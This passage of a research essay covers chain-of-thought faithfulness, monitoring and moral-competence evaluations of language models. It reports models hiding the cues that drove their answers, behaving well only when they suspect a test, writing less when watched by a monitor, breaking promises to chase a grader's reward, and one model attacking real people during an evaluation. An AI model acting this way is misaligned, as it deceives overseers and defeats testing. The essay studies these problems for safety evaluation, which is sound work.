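A stated reason that omits the cue may still have helped produce the answer. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, took cases where a model had followed a hint without mentioning it and replaced the whole reasoning trace with three dots. If the answer changes, it depended on the trace. The hint then probably worked at least partly by influencing the reasoning, so the stated reason was incomplete but did contribute to the answer.

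### Shortening or altering the trace

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham et al., 2023) describes several tests that alter a model's reasoning trace, such as replacing it with filler, cutting it short and asking for the answer immediately, or inserting a mistake and letting the model continue from there. If the answer changes, it depended on the altered part; otherwise, the model may have settled on it earlier. The results varied greatly between tasks. Answers depended most on the trace in two sets of logic and algebra questions, possibly because the model couldn't solve them without writing out its reasoning.

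Quanta Magazine describes a 2025 study from Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley, in which 30% to 60% of the steps in open reasoning models' traces had minimal effect on their answers to maths questions. Removing half the steps barely hurt performance. But a step with no effect may still be genuine reasoning. For example, checking a sum that is already right doesn't change the answer.

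Capable models may also notice an inserted error and correct it. *Fragile Thoughts* (Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal, 2026) gave 13 models partly solved school maths problems with an error in the last step, such as 9 × 4 = 15. The smallest models' accuracy fell by 50% to 60%, while larger models lost much less. The larger models may have ignored the faulty step or corrected it. Accuracy alone can't show which, so a reviewer has to look at what the model writes next. The researchers also supplied the partial solutions, so the experiment doesn't show how much a model relies on its own reasoning.

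Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, match the tests to three ways in which a trace can mislead:

- The model may have settled on an answer before writing the justification. Cue tests look for this.
- The model may need to write something in order to compute the answer, while the words don't describe the computation. Altering or removing parts of the trace can reveal this.
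- The wording may carry hidden information. To check, a researcher rewords the trace without changing its apparent meaning. If performance drops, the exact words mattered in a way that a reader couldn't see.

No single test catches all three. Davies and Bearman checked what the leading developers publish and found that none reports a full set of tests. Anthropic and OpenAI report some faithfulness tests but measure different things, and Google DeepMind doesn't systematically include such tests in its safety reports.

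### Looking inside the model

Researchers with access to a model's internals can check whether its answer is predictable from its internal activity before it gives a reason, as in the tool-calling experiment described earlier. A successful prediction shows that the information was present, but doesn't show that the model used it. In the workplace-policy tests, for example, the models often preferred forbidden calls even though their internal activity carried information about which calls were forbidden.

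The evidence is stronger when researchers change the model's internal activity and its action changes too, as also happened in the tool-calling experiment. But a large change to that activity may create a cause that isn't there in normal use. These methods also require the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, so a hospital or bank that rents a commercial model usually can't use them.

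### Detecting unfaithful reasons more cheaply

Rerunning every decision many times is expensive, so a reviewer would like to find suspect reasons from the trace alone. Angdembay and colleagues examined how well this works, using *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025), a collection of traces that people had labelled as faithful or unfaithful. It contains 1,304 labelled traces from Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash, covering logic, algebra, biology and common misconceptions. They could sort all but one by whether the answer was right:

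| | Faithful | Unfaithful | Share unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right answer** | 682 | 107 | 14% |
| **Wrong answer** | 281 | 233 | 45% |

About 69% of the unfaithful traces came with wrong answers, so a detector can seem to detect unfaithfulness when it only detects wrong answers. Angdembay and colleagues scored each detector by how often it would rank a random unfaithful trace as more suspicious than a random faithful one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Judging traces only by whether their answers were right would score 0.70. None of the automatic measures scored higher, including the effect of deleting steps and whether each step followed from the earlier ones.

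To remove this advantage, the researchers scored right and wrong answers separately. On right answers, three automatic measures scored between 0.63 and 0.67. On wrong answers, they couldn't distinguish any of the measures from chance, although the samples were small enough to hide a modest effect. An AI judge, GPT-4o-mini, which read the question and the trace but not the answer key, did better than the automatic measures on both right and wrong answers.

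| Detector | All answers | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of deleting steps, reversed | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| AI judge | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.68 |

The first row is reversed because the measure pointed the wrong way. It deletes each step in turn and averages the change in the probability of the final answer:

score = average of |P(answer, full trace) − P(answer, trace without the step)|

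A high score is supposed to mean that the answer depended on the reasoning, and so that the reasoning was faithful. But among right answers, the faithful traces averaged 0.23 and the unfaithful ones 0.41, so a reviewer who used the score as intended would have trusted the wrong traces. Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model can work out a missing step again if it has really solved the problem, but not if it has built a justification around a fixed answer.

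The labels are also open to some doubt, because the people who labelled the traces couldn't observe what had caused an answer and probably knew whether it was right. *FaithCoT-Bench* also counts reasoning with gaps, contradictions or irrelevant steps as unfaithful. Such reasoning is unsound, but it could still have produced the answer. Counting it as unfaithful may account for part of the 45% among wrong answers. It could also explain some of the AI judge's success, since the judge and the people all assessed the text.

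Reading the trace works much less well when the trace omits the cause. *When Reading the Chain of Thought Falls Short* presents nine tasks in which the trace may leave out or misrepresent what drives the model's behavior. Human reviewers and AI monitors often did no better than chance on these tasks.

A model's internal activity may help identify unfaithful reasoning when its text doesn't. Angdembay and colleagues trained classifiers on the activity of the two open models. For Llama's wrong answers, where the automatic measures had failed, a classifier scored 0.67. It didn't work on Llama's right answers, while for Qwen they found a clear signal only on right answers. They also made training examples by telling models to justify a given answer. Classifiers easily recognized these artificial justifications, but what they learned didn't carry over to the traces that people had labelled unfaithful.

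### When an unfaithful reason is good enough

Some researchers reply that stated reasons can be useful even if they are imperfect accounts of what happened inside the model. Mayne and colleagues measured one kind of usefulness, which is whether a reason helps to predict the model's next decision. They showed a second model a decision by one of 18 recent models and asked it to predict the decision in a similar case, first without the stated reason and then with it. They reported the improvement as a share of the largest improvement possible:

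gain = (accuracy with the reason − accuracy without it) ÷ (1 − accuracy without it)

If accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, the gain is 33%, because accuracy improved by 10 of the 30 possible percentage points. The gain ranged from 11% to 37% across 7,000 pairs of cases about health, business and ethics, depending on the model that gave the reasons.

Roughly nine-tenths of this gain came from having a plausible reason at all, which didn't require any special knowledge of the model. When the researchers substituted a reason from a different model that had made the same decision, the gain was only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points smaller. That difference suggests that models have some information about themselves that an outside observer lacks.

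Between 5% and 15% of the stated reasons, depending on the model that gave them, led all five predicting models to the wrong prediction. In one case, GPT-5.2 was asked whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue straight, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

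For approving a single decision, an unfaithful reason is good enough if the checker can verify it and it is sufficient to determine the decision, as the strep patient's penicillin allergy is. The debt ratio in the loan example is not sufficient. Claude Sonnet 4 used the same ratio to explain a rejection and an approval, and a loan officer who saw only one of the two files could have accepted either explanation. When a decision leaves room for judgment, there may be a good reason for either outcome, and checking the stated reason won't reveal what decided it. The bank would have to rerun applications with the suspect facts changed, or replace the model's judgment with a fixed limit on debt.

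## Good conduct in moral and safety tests

Suppose a shop uses an AI agent to sell bicycles, and a customer who knows nothing about them asks what one costs. The agent quotes the normal price, although the customer probably wouldn't have noticed a higher one. It may have done so because overcharging would cheat the customer, or because something in the conversation made it suspect a safety test. If it was honest because it suspected a test, it may overcharge the next real customer.

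In 1785, Immanuel Kant gave a similar example of a shopkeeper who charges a child the same price as everyone else, but only because honesty is good for business. Kant thought that this action conforms to duty but has no moral worth. Barbara Herman argued in 1981 that part of the problem is that the profit motive is unreliable, since it leads to honesty only when honesty is profitable.

Later philosophers have disagreed with Kant about which motives give an action moral worth. Nomy Arpaly discusses Huckleberry Finn, who helps Jim escape from slavery while believing that it is wrong to do so. She thinks Huck deserves credit because he is responding to Jim's humanity, which is what makes helping him right. Huck would justify himself badly if asked, but the reason he acts on is good. Julia Markovits holds more generally that an action has moral worth when the agent does it for the reasons that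 make it right.

Herman's point about reliability applies even to very simple systems, so a safety tester can use it without deciding whether a model can deserve credit. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent to play a video game in which it had to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to get there. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent usually ran past it to the right-hand end. It had done very well in training because getting the coin and running right required the same moves in every level. With a language model, it is much harder to know what to change in a test to distinguish the intended goal from another that produces the same behaviour.

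### Moral performance and moral competence

Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and colleagues (2026) apply this distinction to language models in *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*. They define moral competence, in contrast to mere moral performance, as the ability to produce morally appropriate outputs based on morally relevant considerations. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that some people reserve the term for agents with motivation, responsibility and concern for others, and that current models lack moral competence in this stricter sense.

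Haas and colleagues describe three obstacles to measuring competence. The best known is the facsimile problem: a model may reproduce the form of moral reasoning without anything stable behind it. Models learn from a great deal of moral argument, including many of the dilemmas that testers use, so a good answer may imitate someone else's. The second obstacle is that moral decisions depend on many considerations, some of them not moral, and it is hard to tell which ones mattered. The third is that people with different moral views can reasonably want different answers. Haas and colleagues propose combining adversarial tests, which try to make the model fail, with confirmatory tests, which look for positive signs of competence.

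### Testing whether moral considerations do the work

In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) split moral competence into five tasks: identifying the relevant features of a case, weighing them, explaining why each one matters, reaching an overall judgment, and noticing what further information would help. They gave twelve published moral scenarios to members of the public and to six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Then 590 other people compared pairs of answers.

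No model did significantly worse than the human answers on any task, even though the researchers had picked the best human answer for each scenario. GPT-4o did significantly better on four of the five tasks, but its advantages were small. Its largest advantage, in identifying relevant features, corresponds to winning about 58% of comparisons with the human answers.

The published scenarios left out most irrelevant details, which made the relevant features easier to pick out. Kilov and colleagues therefore wrote twelve new scenarios that buried the relevant features among irrelevant details. Several models now did significantly worse than people at picking out what mattered. These models are old, and newer ones may do better, but the reversal is a good reason to distrust tests that contain only relevant facts. The scores are also limited as evidence of competence, because the judges compared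 written answers, which contain the stated reasons but can't show what produced the verdicts.

In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) ignored the stated reasons and tested whether the models' choices were transitive. Transitivity means that if a model judges A morally worse than B, and B worse than C, it also judges A worse than C. If a model's choices aren't transitive, no ranking fits them, so the model can't have been choosing by how wrong each option is.

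The researchers used short descriptions of violations of seven moral principles, such as physical care, fairness and loyalty. Seven principles make 21 pairs, and for each pair the model had to say which violation was worse. There were six sets of descriptions, from severe to mild, and the researchers presented each set in two orders, which gave 12 sets of choices for each of five models, or 60 in all. They read the probability of each choice directly from the model's output. They then applied three tests:

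| Test | Sets that passed |
|---|---|
| A single ranking predicts the more probable choice in every pair | 36 of 60 |
| A single ranking predicts every choice with at least 90% probability | 8 of 60 |
| The probabilities fit a mixture of several rankings | 13 of 60 |

The mixture test allows for a model that draws on different moral outlooks at different times. A model can fail it even after passing the single-ranking test. Suppose a model always rates A worse than B and B worse than C, but rates A worse than C only half the time. No mixture of rankings can explain this, because every ranking that puts A as worse than B and B as worse than C also puts A as worse than C.

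Wasson and colleagues call the structure they found partial and unstable, but the 36 passes are far more than chance would produce. If a model picked the worse violation in each pair at random, its 21 choices would form a consistent ranking only about once in 400 sets. The 90% test may also be too strict for moral judgment, because a thoughtful person might be nearly undecided between two violations that are about equally bad.

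The effect of presentation order is more damaging. In 26 of 30 comparisons, swapping which violation came first changed the model's ranking or the pattern of its inconsistencies. In one set, Grok ranked physical harm as the worst violation before the swap and second from the bottom after it. The order of the descriptions has no moral relevance. A tendency to favor the first option might even explain some of the consistent rankings, if the researchers listed the principles in the same sequence throughout.

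When the researchers averaged each model's 12 sets of choices, four of the five models had a consistent ranking, with physical harm as the worst violation and disloyalty as the least bad, much as most people rank them. But for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking matched none of the individual sets. A tester who reported only the average would have missed this and credited these three models with a moral outlook that they never applied in any set of choices.

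The experiment tested only models answering without a reasoning trace, so it doesn't show whether reasoning would make their choices more consistent. Passing the transitivity test wouldn't prove competence either, because a model that always picked the longer description would be perfectly transitive.

*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) found a similar sensitivity in agents. In one of its three scenarios, an agent monitoring an industrial site detects a chemical leak. The agent can wait, or it can enter a code to intervene, which its instructions forbid without a manager's approval. The researchers wrote five versions of each scenario with the same facts in different words, and ran each version 100 times at each of five levels of severity. In the most extreme case, rewording alone changed the rate at which a model acted by 99 percentage points.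 None of the nine models behaved coherently across all three scenarios.

The largest shifts are good evidence that something other than the morally relevant facts decided some of the cases. They don't show that rewording would lead a model to do something plainly wrong, because both options in these dilemmas were defensible. Libert and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that such agents cannot yet be aligned with human values at all.

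### The case that models reason well

Zhu and Lazar (2026) argue in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* that the pessimists have overstated their evidence. Lazar also co-wrote *Discerning What Matters*, so the disagreement is partly within one research program.

Zhu and Lazar re-examined MoReBench, a collection of moral dilemmas for which philosophers wrote marking criteria. Models' answers had typically met between 60% and 75% of the criteria, weighted by importance. Zhu and Lazar object that one answer to a dilemma needn't mention everything a philosopher might think of, so they asked the models to write marking criteria themselves. The lists by three leading models captured 83.6% to 89.0% of the content of the philosophers' lists. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 89.0% this way, compared with 70.9% for its ordinary answers to the same cases.

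They also found that 44% of MoReBench's criteria violated the benchmark's instruction to its writers to keep each criterion general enough for most good answers to meet, some because they combined several demands. After two models rewrote these criteria, the average score rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

The first result is convincing evidence that models, when asked, can list the considerations that philosophers care about. It is less clear how much skill this takes. Llama 3.2 3B, a tiny model by current standards, captured 81.2%. Zhu and Lazar take this to mean that even small models have a lot of moral knowledge. It could also mean that a fairly generic checklist will match most of the criteria. Scoring each list against the criteria for a different dilemma would help decide between these explanations.

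The higher scores after the rewrite are harder to interpret, because making a criterion more general nearly always makes it easier to meet. Gemma 3 4B, another small model, met 4,013 of the 4,581 rewritten criteria that earn points, and the much larger Claude Sonnet 4 met 3,956. Either the two models are about equally good at moral analysis, or the new criteria are too easy to reveal a difference. Nobody scored human philosophers' answers in the same way, so we can't tell whether the original scores of 60% to 75% were poor.

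Much of the dispute goes away once we separate a model's stated reasons from its operative ones. Zhu and Lazar show that models can state the relevant considerations. Wasson and colleagues, and Libert and colleagues, show that irrelevant features can change a model's verdict. Both can be true of the same model. Zhu and Lazar accept that their results leave open whether models reach their judgments for the right sort of reasons, and that a model could do well on their task and still fail in messier situations.

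Researchers disagree about how much a tidy dilemma can reveal. Zhu and Lazar count a good written analysis as evidence that a model can weigh considerations. Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, are more skeptical of such scoring, because a model can earn credit for mentioning a consideration that plays no part in its conclusion. They want testers to score the deliberation and the decision separately. Even then, to establish competence as Haas and colleagues define it, a tester has to change the considerations, as in the loan example, and see whether the verdict changes when it should and only then.

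### Behaving well because it might be a test

Safety tests can also cause the good behavior they are meant to measure. A model may realize it is being tested because the company is implausible, the temptation is oddly convenient or the style of the scenario is familiar. If it then behaves well because testers reward good behavior, it is like Kant's shopkeeper, who is honest because honesty is good for business, and the result is weak evidence of how the model will behave in deployment.

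*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an evaluation in 96% of runs of one test. According to the Chinese news site Ifeng's account of the findings (2026), Google's Gemini 4 Argon also showed such suspicion, writing in its reasoning trace that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching, so suspicion can change the stated reason as well as the action.

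The 96% measures how often the model considered the possibility, not how often the possibility changed what it did. A new employee may wonder all day whether the boss is watching and still work the same way they would alone.

Anthropic's November 2026 assessment of Mythos 5.2 comes closer to measuring the effect. Researchers used tools that read a model's internal activity on transcripts of simulated situations, and a judge scored each transcript out of 10 on whether the model internally treated the situation as a test and let that shape a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of transcripts scored 6 or more, the level at which the judge saw a connection to something the model did. The figure was 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. These figures can't be compared with AISI's 96%, which came from a different test and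 counted something else.

The 43% figure doesn't show whether test awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much, which is what a buyer would most like to know. The post objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of either. Suspicion could have "shaped" a choice by leading the model to refuse to do harm, or by leading it to take a risk that it thought was harmless in a simulation. Anthropic acknowledges that test awareness affects how confident it can be, but rates the risk from misalignment as low. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agrees with that rating.

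Reading the trace won't settle whether a model recognized a test, because the model can do so without writing it down. *where we are on evaluation awareness* describes internal evidence that an earlier Mythos model did this and adjusted its behavior. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as one limitation that test awareness may be more common than the company believes.

### Separating suspicion from its effect

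The obvious comparison is between runs where the model suspected a test and runs where it didn't. With suspicion in 96% of runs, only 4 in every 100 are left for comparison, and those may differ in other ways. It is better to keep the task the same and change what the model believes about it. Here are invented results for two bicycle-selling agents, both of which mention a possible test in nearly every ordinary run:

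| Normal price quoted, out of 100 runs (invented) | Agent P | Agent Q |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test | 97 | 97 |
| Same test, with the signs of a test removed | 96 | 71 |
| Agent told that the test measures honesty | 98 | 99 |
| Agent told that the test measures sales | 95 | 52 |

Agent P and Agent Q both suspect they are being tested, and both are honest. Agent P would be honest without the suspicion, but much of Agent Q's honesty depends on it and on a guess about what the tester wants to see.

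A model's guess about what a test measures seems to matter more than its suspicion that it is being tested. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied how OpenAI's agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it the correct objective and telling it an incorrect one shifted its success rate substantially in opposite directions. All six models also did worse in the tests than in comparable real use, whereas the usual worry is that models do better in tests. The gap was largest for the models that most often guessed the objective wrongly, so suspicion of a test can make a model look less safe than it is.

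A small experiment on Claude Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, points the other way. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) used a task with a planted opportunity to cheat. Cheating fell from 34% of runs to 7% when the prompt included a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behavior. For Fable 5.1, the same line made little difference (57% to 53%). The post calls its findings very tentative, and the figures come from a single environment. The added line also hinted at what the benchmark measured, so the result may fit OpenAI's finding better than it first appears.

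Telling a model what a test measures has a drawback, which is that the model may treat the statement as an instruction. An agent that hears "this test measures sales" might reasonably conclude that the shop wants sales. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and OpenAI avoided this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). As the Chinese outlet TMTPost (2026) describes it, they trained two copies of the same model on artificial documents until the copies held opposite beliefs:

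- One copy learned that the company's leaders value honesty, but that the automatic grader rewards finishing the task, even by lying.
- The other learned that the leaders value finishing the task, but that the grader rewards honesty.

Both copies then promised a supervisor not to edit a file that they had to edit to complete the task. If the model cared about the leaders' wishes, the first copy would keep the promise and the second might break it. A late training version of OpenAI's o3 did the opposite. The first copy, which believed the grader rewarded finishing, broke the promise 87% of the time, while the second, which believed the grader rewarded honesty, broke it 9% of the time. Someone who tested only the second copy would have found that it kept the promise in 91% of runs. The model is old, but the method directly tests which reason drives the model's behavior, because only the beliefs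 differ between the copies.

Another check is to compare what a model writes about a test with what it does when it believes the situation is real. In July 2026, during an AISI security evaluation, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, and gave invalid justifications. But it also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. In those cases, a belief that nobody was real can't explain why the model attacked.

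AISI and Anthropic disagree about why newer models behaved better than Mythos 5. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) gives two possible explanations, improved training and awareness of being tested. Either would lead to better behavior, so the test results alone can't show which is correct. Repeating the tests without signs that they are tests could. If training is the explanation, as in Anthropic's experiment on training with reasons, the improvement should remain.

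Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behavior as important evidence of a fault, even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Good behavior in a test that the model has recognized deserves less weight, unless someone has also checked how the model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test.

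## Whether a poor justification predicts later errors

A flawed reason behind a right action is worrying mainly because it could lead the model to treat a later patient wrongly, but it may never do any harm. A model might write once that streptococci "resist penicillin" while recommending a drug it would have recommended anyway, and then treat the next hundred patients correctly.

The question is whether a model makes more errors on later, related cases after a right decision with a wrong reason than after a right decision with a sound reason, allowing for the difficulty of the cases and the model's confidence.

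The question covers only right decisions because a model that gets one case wrong will probably get similar cases wrong, whatever reason it gave. The errors must come in later cases because bad reasoning and a wrong answer in the same response are often a single mistake. Difficulty and confidence matter because an evaluator can usually measure them more easily than the quality of a reason, so grading reasons is worth the effort only if it predicts later errors better than they do alone. In the Spanish examination study, confidence could not replace grading.

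None of the studies below answers the whole question for AI models, though several answer part of it.

### Why a raw correlation misleads

Hard problems produce both bad reasons and errors. In these invented results, the reason makes no difference to later errors at either level of difficulty:

| Invented results | Errors after a flawed reason | Errors after a sound reason |
|---|---|---|
| Easy cases | 2 of 40 (5%) | 38 of 760 (5%) |
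| Hard cases | 12 of 60 (20%) | 28 of 140 (20%) |
| All cases | 14 of 100 (14%) | 66 of 900 (7%) |

Most of the flawed reasons came from hard cases, where the model makes more errors anyway, so the nearly doubled risk in the bottom row can't be attributed to the flawed reasons alone.

Real models show the first half of this pattern. In the results described earlier, shortcuts became more common on harder problems. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) trained models on school maths problems whose reasoning steps a program could check. Right answers and valid traces nearly always went together on problems like those in training, but less often as the problems grew deeper than any in training.

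Harder questions can lead to both longer reasoning and more errors, so it is easy to mistake a question's difficulty for a warning sign in the reasoning. For example, Moëll, Sand Aronsson and Akbar (2025), in *Medical reasoning in LLMs*, gave DeepSeek R1 100 questions in the format of the American medical licensing examination. Its reasoning traces averaged 3,648 characters for the 93 right answers and 8,118 for the 7 wrong ones. The researchers suggest treating answers with traces under 5,000 characters as more trustworthy.

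The study didn't control for difficulty, and a hard question could cause both a long trace and a wrong answer. The 5,000-character threshold would also raise many false alarms. If trace lengths were normally distributed, about a quarter of the right answers would exceed it, producing more than 20 false alarms while catching at most 7 errors.

*Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026) reports that longer traces were less accurate in ordinary samples from a small Qwen model, with a correlation of −0.252. Among traces that followed the same plan and differed only in wordiness, the correlation was about zero. Longer traces in the ordinary samples were less accurate because the model wrote more on the problems it found hard.

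### A test that would answer the question

A direct test needs related cases, or siblings, on which the flawed rule and the sound rule lead to different actions. For the strep patient, the evaluator could write two:

| Sibling case | Rule: streptococci "resist penicillin" | Rule: avoid penicillins if allergic |
|---|---|---|
| Strep, no allergy | Azithromycin | Amoxicillin |
| Strep, another patient with the allergy | Azithromycin | Azithromycin |

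If flawed reasons are followed by more errors on the first sibling but not the second, the model has probably carried the flawed rule over. If they are followed by more errors on both, the flawed reason is more likely a sign of something else, such as the model being bad at prescribing in general.

The whole test would go as follows:

1. Choose a few hundred cases or more. For each, write siblings aimed at the likeliest flawed rule before running the model, so that decisions with sound reasons face the same tests as decisions with flawed ones.
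2. Run the model on the original cases and keep the right decisions. Graders who can't see any later results score the reasons.
3. Run the model on the siblings in fresh sessions and record the errors.
4. Predict those errors from difficulty and confidence alone, then again with the reason score added. Compare the two predictions on cases that played no part in fitting them.

For step 4, the evaluator can use the Brier score, which is the average of (predicted probability − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. A prediction of 10% scores 0.01 if no error follows and 0.81 if one does. Lower is better, so the reason score is useful if adding it as a predictor lowers the average.

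The evaluator should measure difficulty by other models' results on the same cases. If the measure were how often this model fails on the sibling cases, the prediction would be based on the same errors it is meant to predict.

A single stated reason can help predict later errors only as evidence of how the model tends to handle that kind of case. Suppose a model without memory answers the same question twice and gives a sound reason once and a flawed one once. Nothing carries over from either answer, so its errors in later sessions can't depend on which reason it gave. It is therefore better to run each original case many times and use the share of flawed reasons as the score. The evaluator must then test whether that score is related to later errors across different cases or models, which makes it harder to rule out differences in difficulty and ability as the explanation.

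If the test finds no relationship, it may be that poor justifications don't predict later errors, but there are at least two other possible explanations. The graders may have scored the reasons unreliably, which would hide a real effect. Or the stated reasons may not have been what led the model to act, in which case they would be little help in predicting what it does in the next case.

### How many decisions the test needs

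Suppose an evaluator grades 1,000 right decisions and runs one sibling for each. The results, again invented, are:

| Reason for the right decision | Decisions | Followed by an error | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed | 150 | 18 | 12% |
| Sound | 850 | 68 | 8% |

The ratio of the two rates is 12 ÷ 8, or 1.5. To find its 95% interval, first calculate the standard error of its logarithm:

standard error = √(1/18 − 1/150 + 1/68 − 1/850) = about 0.25

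The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 ÷ e^(1.96 × 0.25) to 1.5 × e^(1.96 × 0.25), or about 0.9 to 2.4. Flawed reasons might therefore more than double the error rate or make no difference, and 1,000 graded decisions are too few to tell, even before adjusting for difficulty. The evaluator would need about 3,000 to have an 80% chance of detecting a true ratio of 1.5.

Better siblings can help more than a larger sample. Suppose the first set included many cases where both rules led to the same action, so the flawed rule caused no error. The evaluator replaces them with cases where the rules lead to different actions. Now 45 of the 150 decisions with flawed reasons precede an error, while the other row stays the same. With the same number of decisions, the ratio is 3.75, with an interval of about 2.7 to 5.2.

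An effect can be real but too small to make a useful alarm. If the clinic in the first example sent every decision with a flawed reason for review, it would flag 150 decisions and catch 18 of the 86 later errors. The other 132 flags would be false alarms.

### Predicting errors in the same answer

Most research on traces and errors examines whether the reasoning reveals an error in the answer it accompanies. The findings can help someone decide whether to trust that answer, but they aren't evidence about later cases.

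The largest of these studies is from August 2026. Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, had GPT-4o mark nine behaviors in 15,282 traces from 15 small open models. For each behavior, they calculated:

lift = share of answers right when the behavior is present − share right when it is absent

The text models were right 99.6% of the time when their expressed certainty matched the strength of their reasoning, and 20.0% of the time when it didn't. When the models expressed doubt or confusion, their accuracy was 13.9 percentage points lower.

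The first result is probably inflated, because GPT-4o was shown the reference answer while marking the traces, which makes it more likely to mark a confident trace as overconfident when the answer is wrong. Its marks didn't depend only on whether the answer was right, since it marked confidence as appropriate in just 3.4% of the right answers that it classed as lucky guesses. But GPT-4o also decided which answers were lucky guesses, so the two judgments aren't independent.

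To control for difficulty, the researchers ran two versions of a Qwen model eight times on each of 250 maths problems and compared attempts at the same problem. For the version trained to reason at length, attempts that expressed doubt were about as accurate as the others (+0.6 points). For the other version, they were still 9.4 points less accurate. Doubt from the first version may therefore have been mostly a sign that the problem was hard, though the original figure came from many more models and tasks.

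When the reasoning version corrected itself, it was right 26.7 percentage points more often than in its other attempts at the same problem. The broadest definition of a wrong reason counts corrected mistakes as errors, but an evaluator who wants to predict failures may do better to leave them out.

Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, come closest to the comparison in step 4 above. They predicted whether Qwen3-8B's answers were right using a confidence score already adjusted for topic. Adding observable properties of the trace, such as whether it revised an earlier claim, lowered the Brier score by 4.5% to 15.0% on four sets of questions.

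In one of the study's examples, 74.7% of computer-security answers given with 70% to 80% confidence were right, so the confidence score looked accurate. But only 50.0% were right when the trace had considered several plausible answers, compared with 90.6% of the rest, so the model was overconfident in the first group and underconfident in the second. This is good evidence that a trace can add information to a confidence score. However, the study predicted whether the same answer was right, not whether later answers would be. The trace properties it used also describe how the model wrote its reasoning, not whether the reasoning was sound.

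How much a trace's wording helps predict errors depends on the subject. *CoRA* (2026) tried to predict right answers from the wording of traces alone. Many of its scores on medical and general science questions were between 0.50 and 0.60, where 0.5 is chance, while maths questions gave a clearer signal. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) controlled for the question and the length of the trace, and found that hedging was more frequent in wrong answers on one set of tasks. On another set, the estimate was too uncertain to show whether hedging was more or less frequent in wrong answers. More varied vocabulary went with wrong answers on the first set and with right answers on the second. A warning sign found in maths traces may therefore not work on a clinic's prescriptions.

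*Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues, 2026) looks at parts of the trace, studying how accuracy and commitment to an answer change as the trace proceeds. That could show when an answer starts to go wrong, but this study too concerns the answer at the end of the same trace, not the model's answer in the next case.

### Changed problems and repeated runs

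A few studies do test models on related problems. Zhou, Bardoliya and colleagues (2026), in *Program-of-Thought Reveals LLM Abstraction Ceilings*, used 1,121 school maths problems and 6,701 variants, about six for each original. Only the numbers differed, so the same method should have solved an original and all its variants. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-OSS-120B solved 97.3% of the originals and 72.6% of the variants.

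They also counted families in which a model solved the original but failed at least one sibling. When Llama-3.1-8B wrote its solutions as short computer programs, this happened in 431 of the about 937 families whose original it solved, or roughly 46%.

That figure has two caveats. About 8% of the siblings had a wrong answer in the key, and one wrong answer there is enough to put a whole family in the count. Each family also has about six siblings, so at least one failure is much more likely than a failure on any particular sibling.

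More importantly, Zhou and colleagues didn't grade the reasons behind the right answers, so we can't tell whether the models failed more often where their reasons were flawed. Their use of programs suggests an easy way to find out, which is to rerun each program with different numbers. Suppose a problem asks how many packs of 6 books a school needs for 24 students, and the model's program divides 24 by 6 and correctly gets 4. With 25 students, the same program gives 4.17, although the school needs 5 packs. The first answer was right by luck, because 24 happens to be divisible by 6, much like the pupils' rules that work only for some numbers.

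An evaluator could rerun the original program with each sibling problem's numbers, which would reveal the flaw without a human grader. The evaluator would then ask the model to solve the sibling problems from scratch to see whether it repeats the mistake, because it might round up correctly when the numbers don't divide evenly. Between 6% and 9% of the school problems depend on rounding, so there should be enough to try this test.

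Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, changed problems in another way. Thirty-eight models answered 60 graduate economics problems, with and without an irrelevant passage, or red herring, that left the right answer unchanged. An AI judge graded the answers and the reasoning. When the models had to explain themselves, the results were:

| Share of responses | Without the red herring | With it |
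|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 0.622 | 0.491 |
| Correct reasoning | 0.579 | 0.459 |
| Answer follows from the reasoning | 0.859 | 0.846 |
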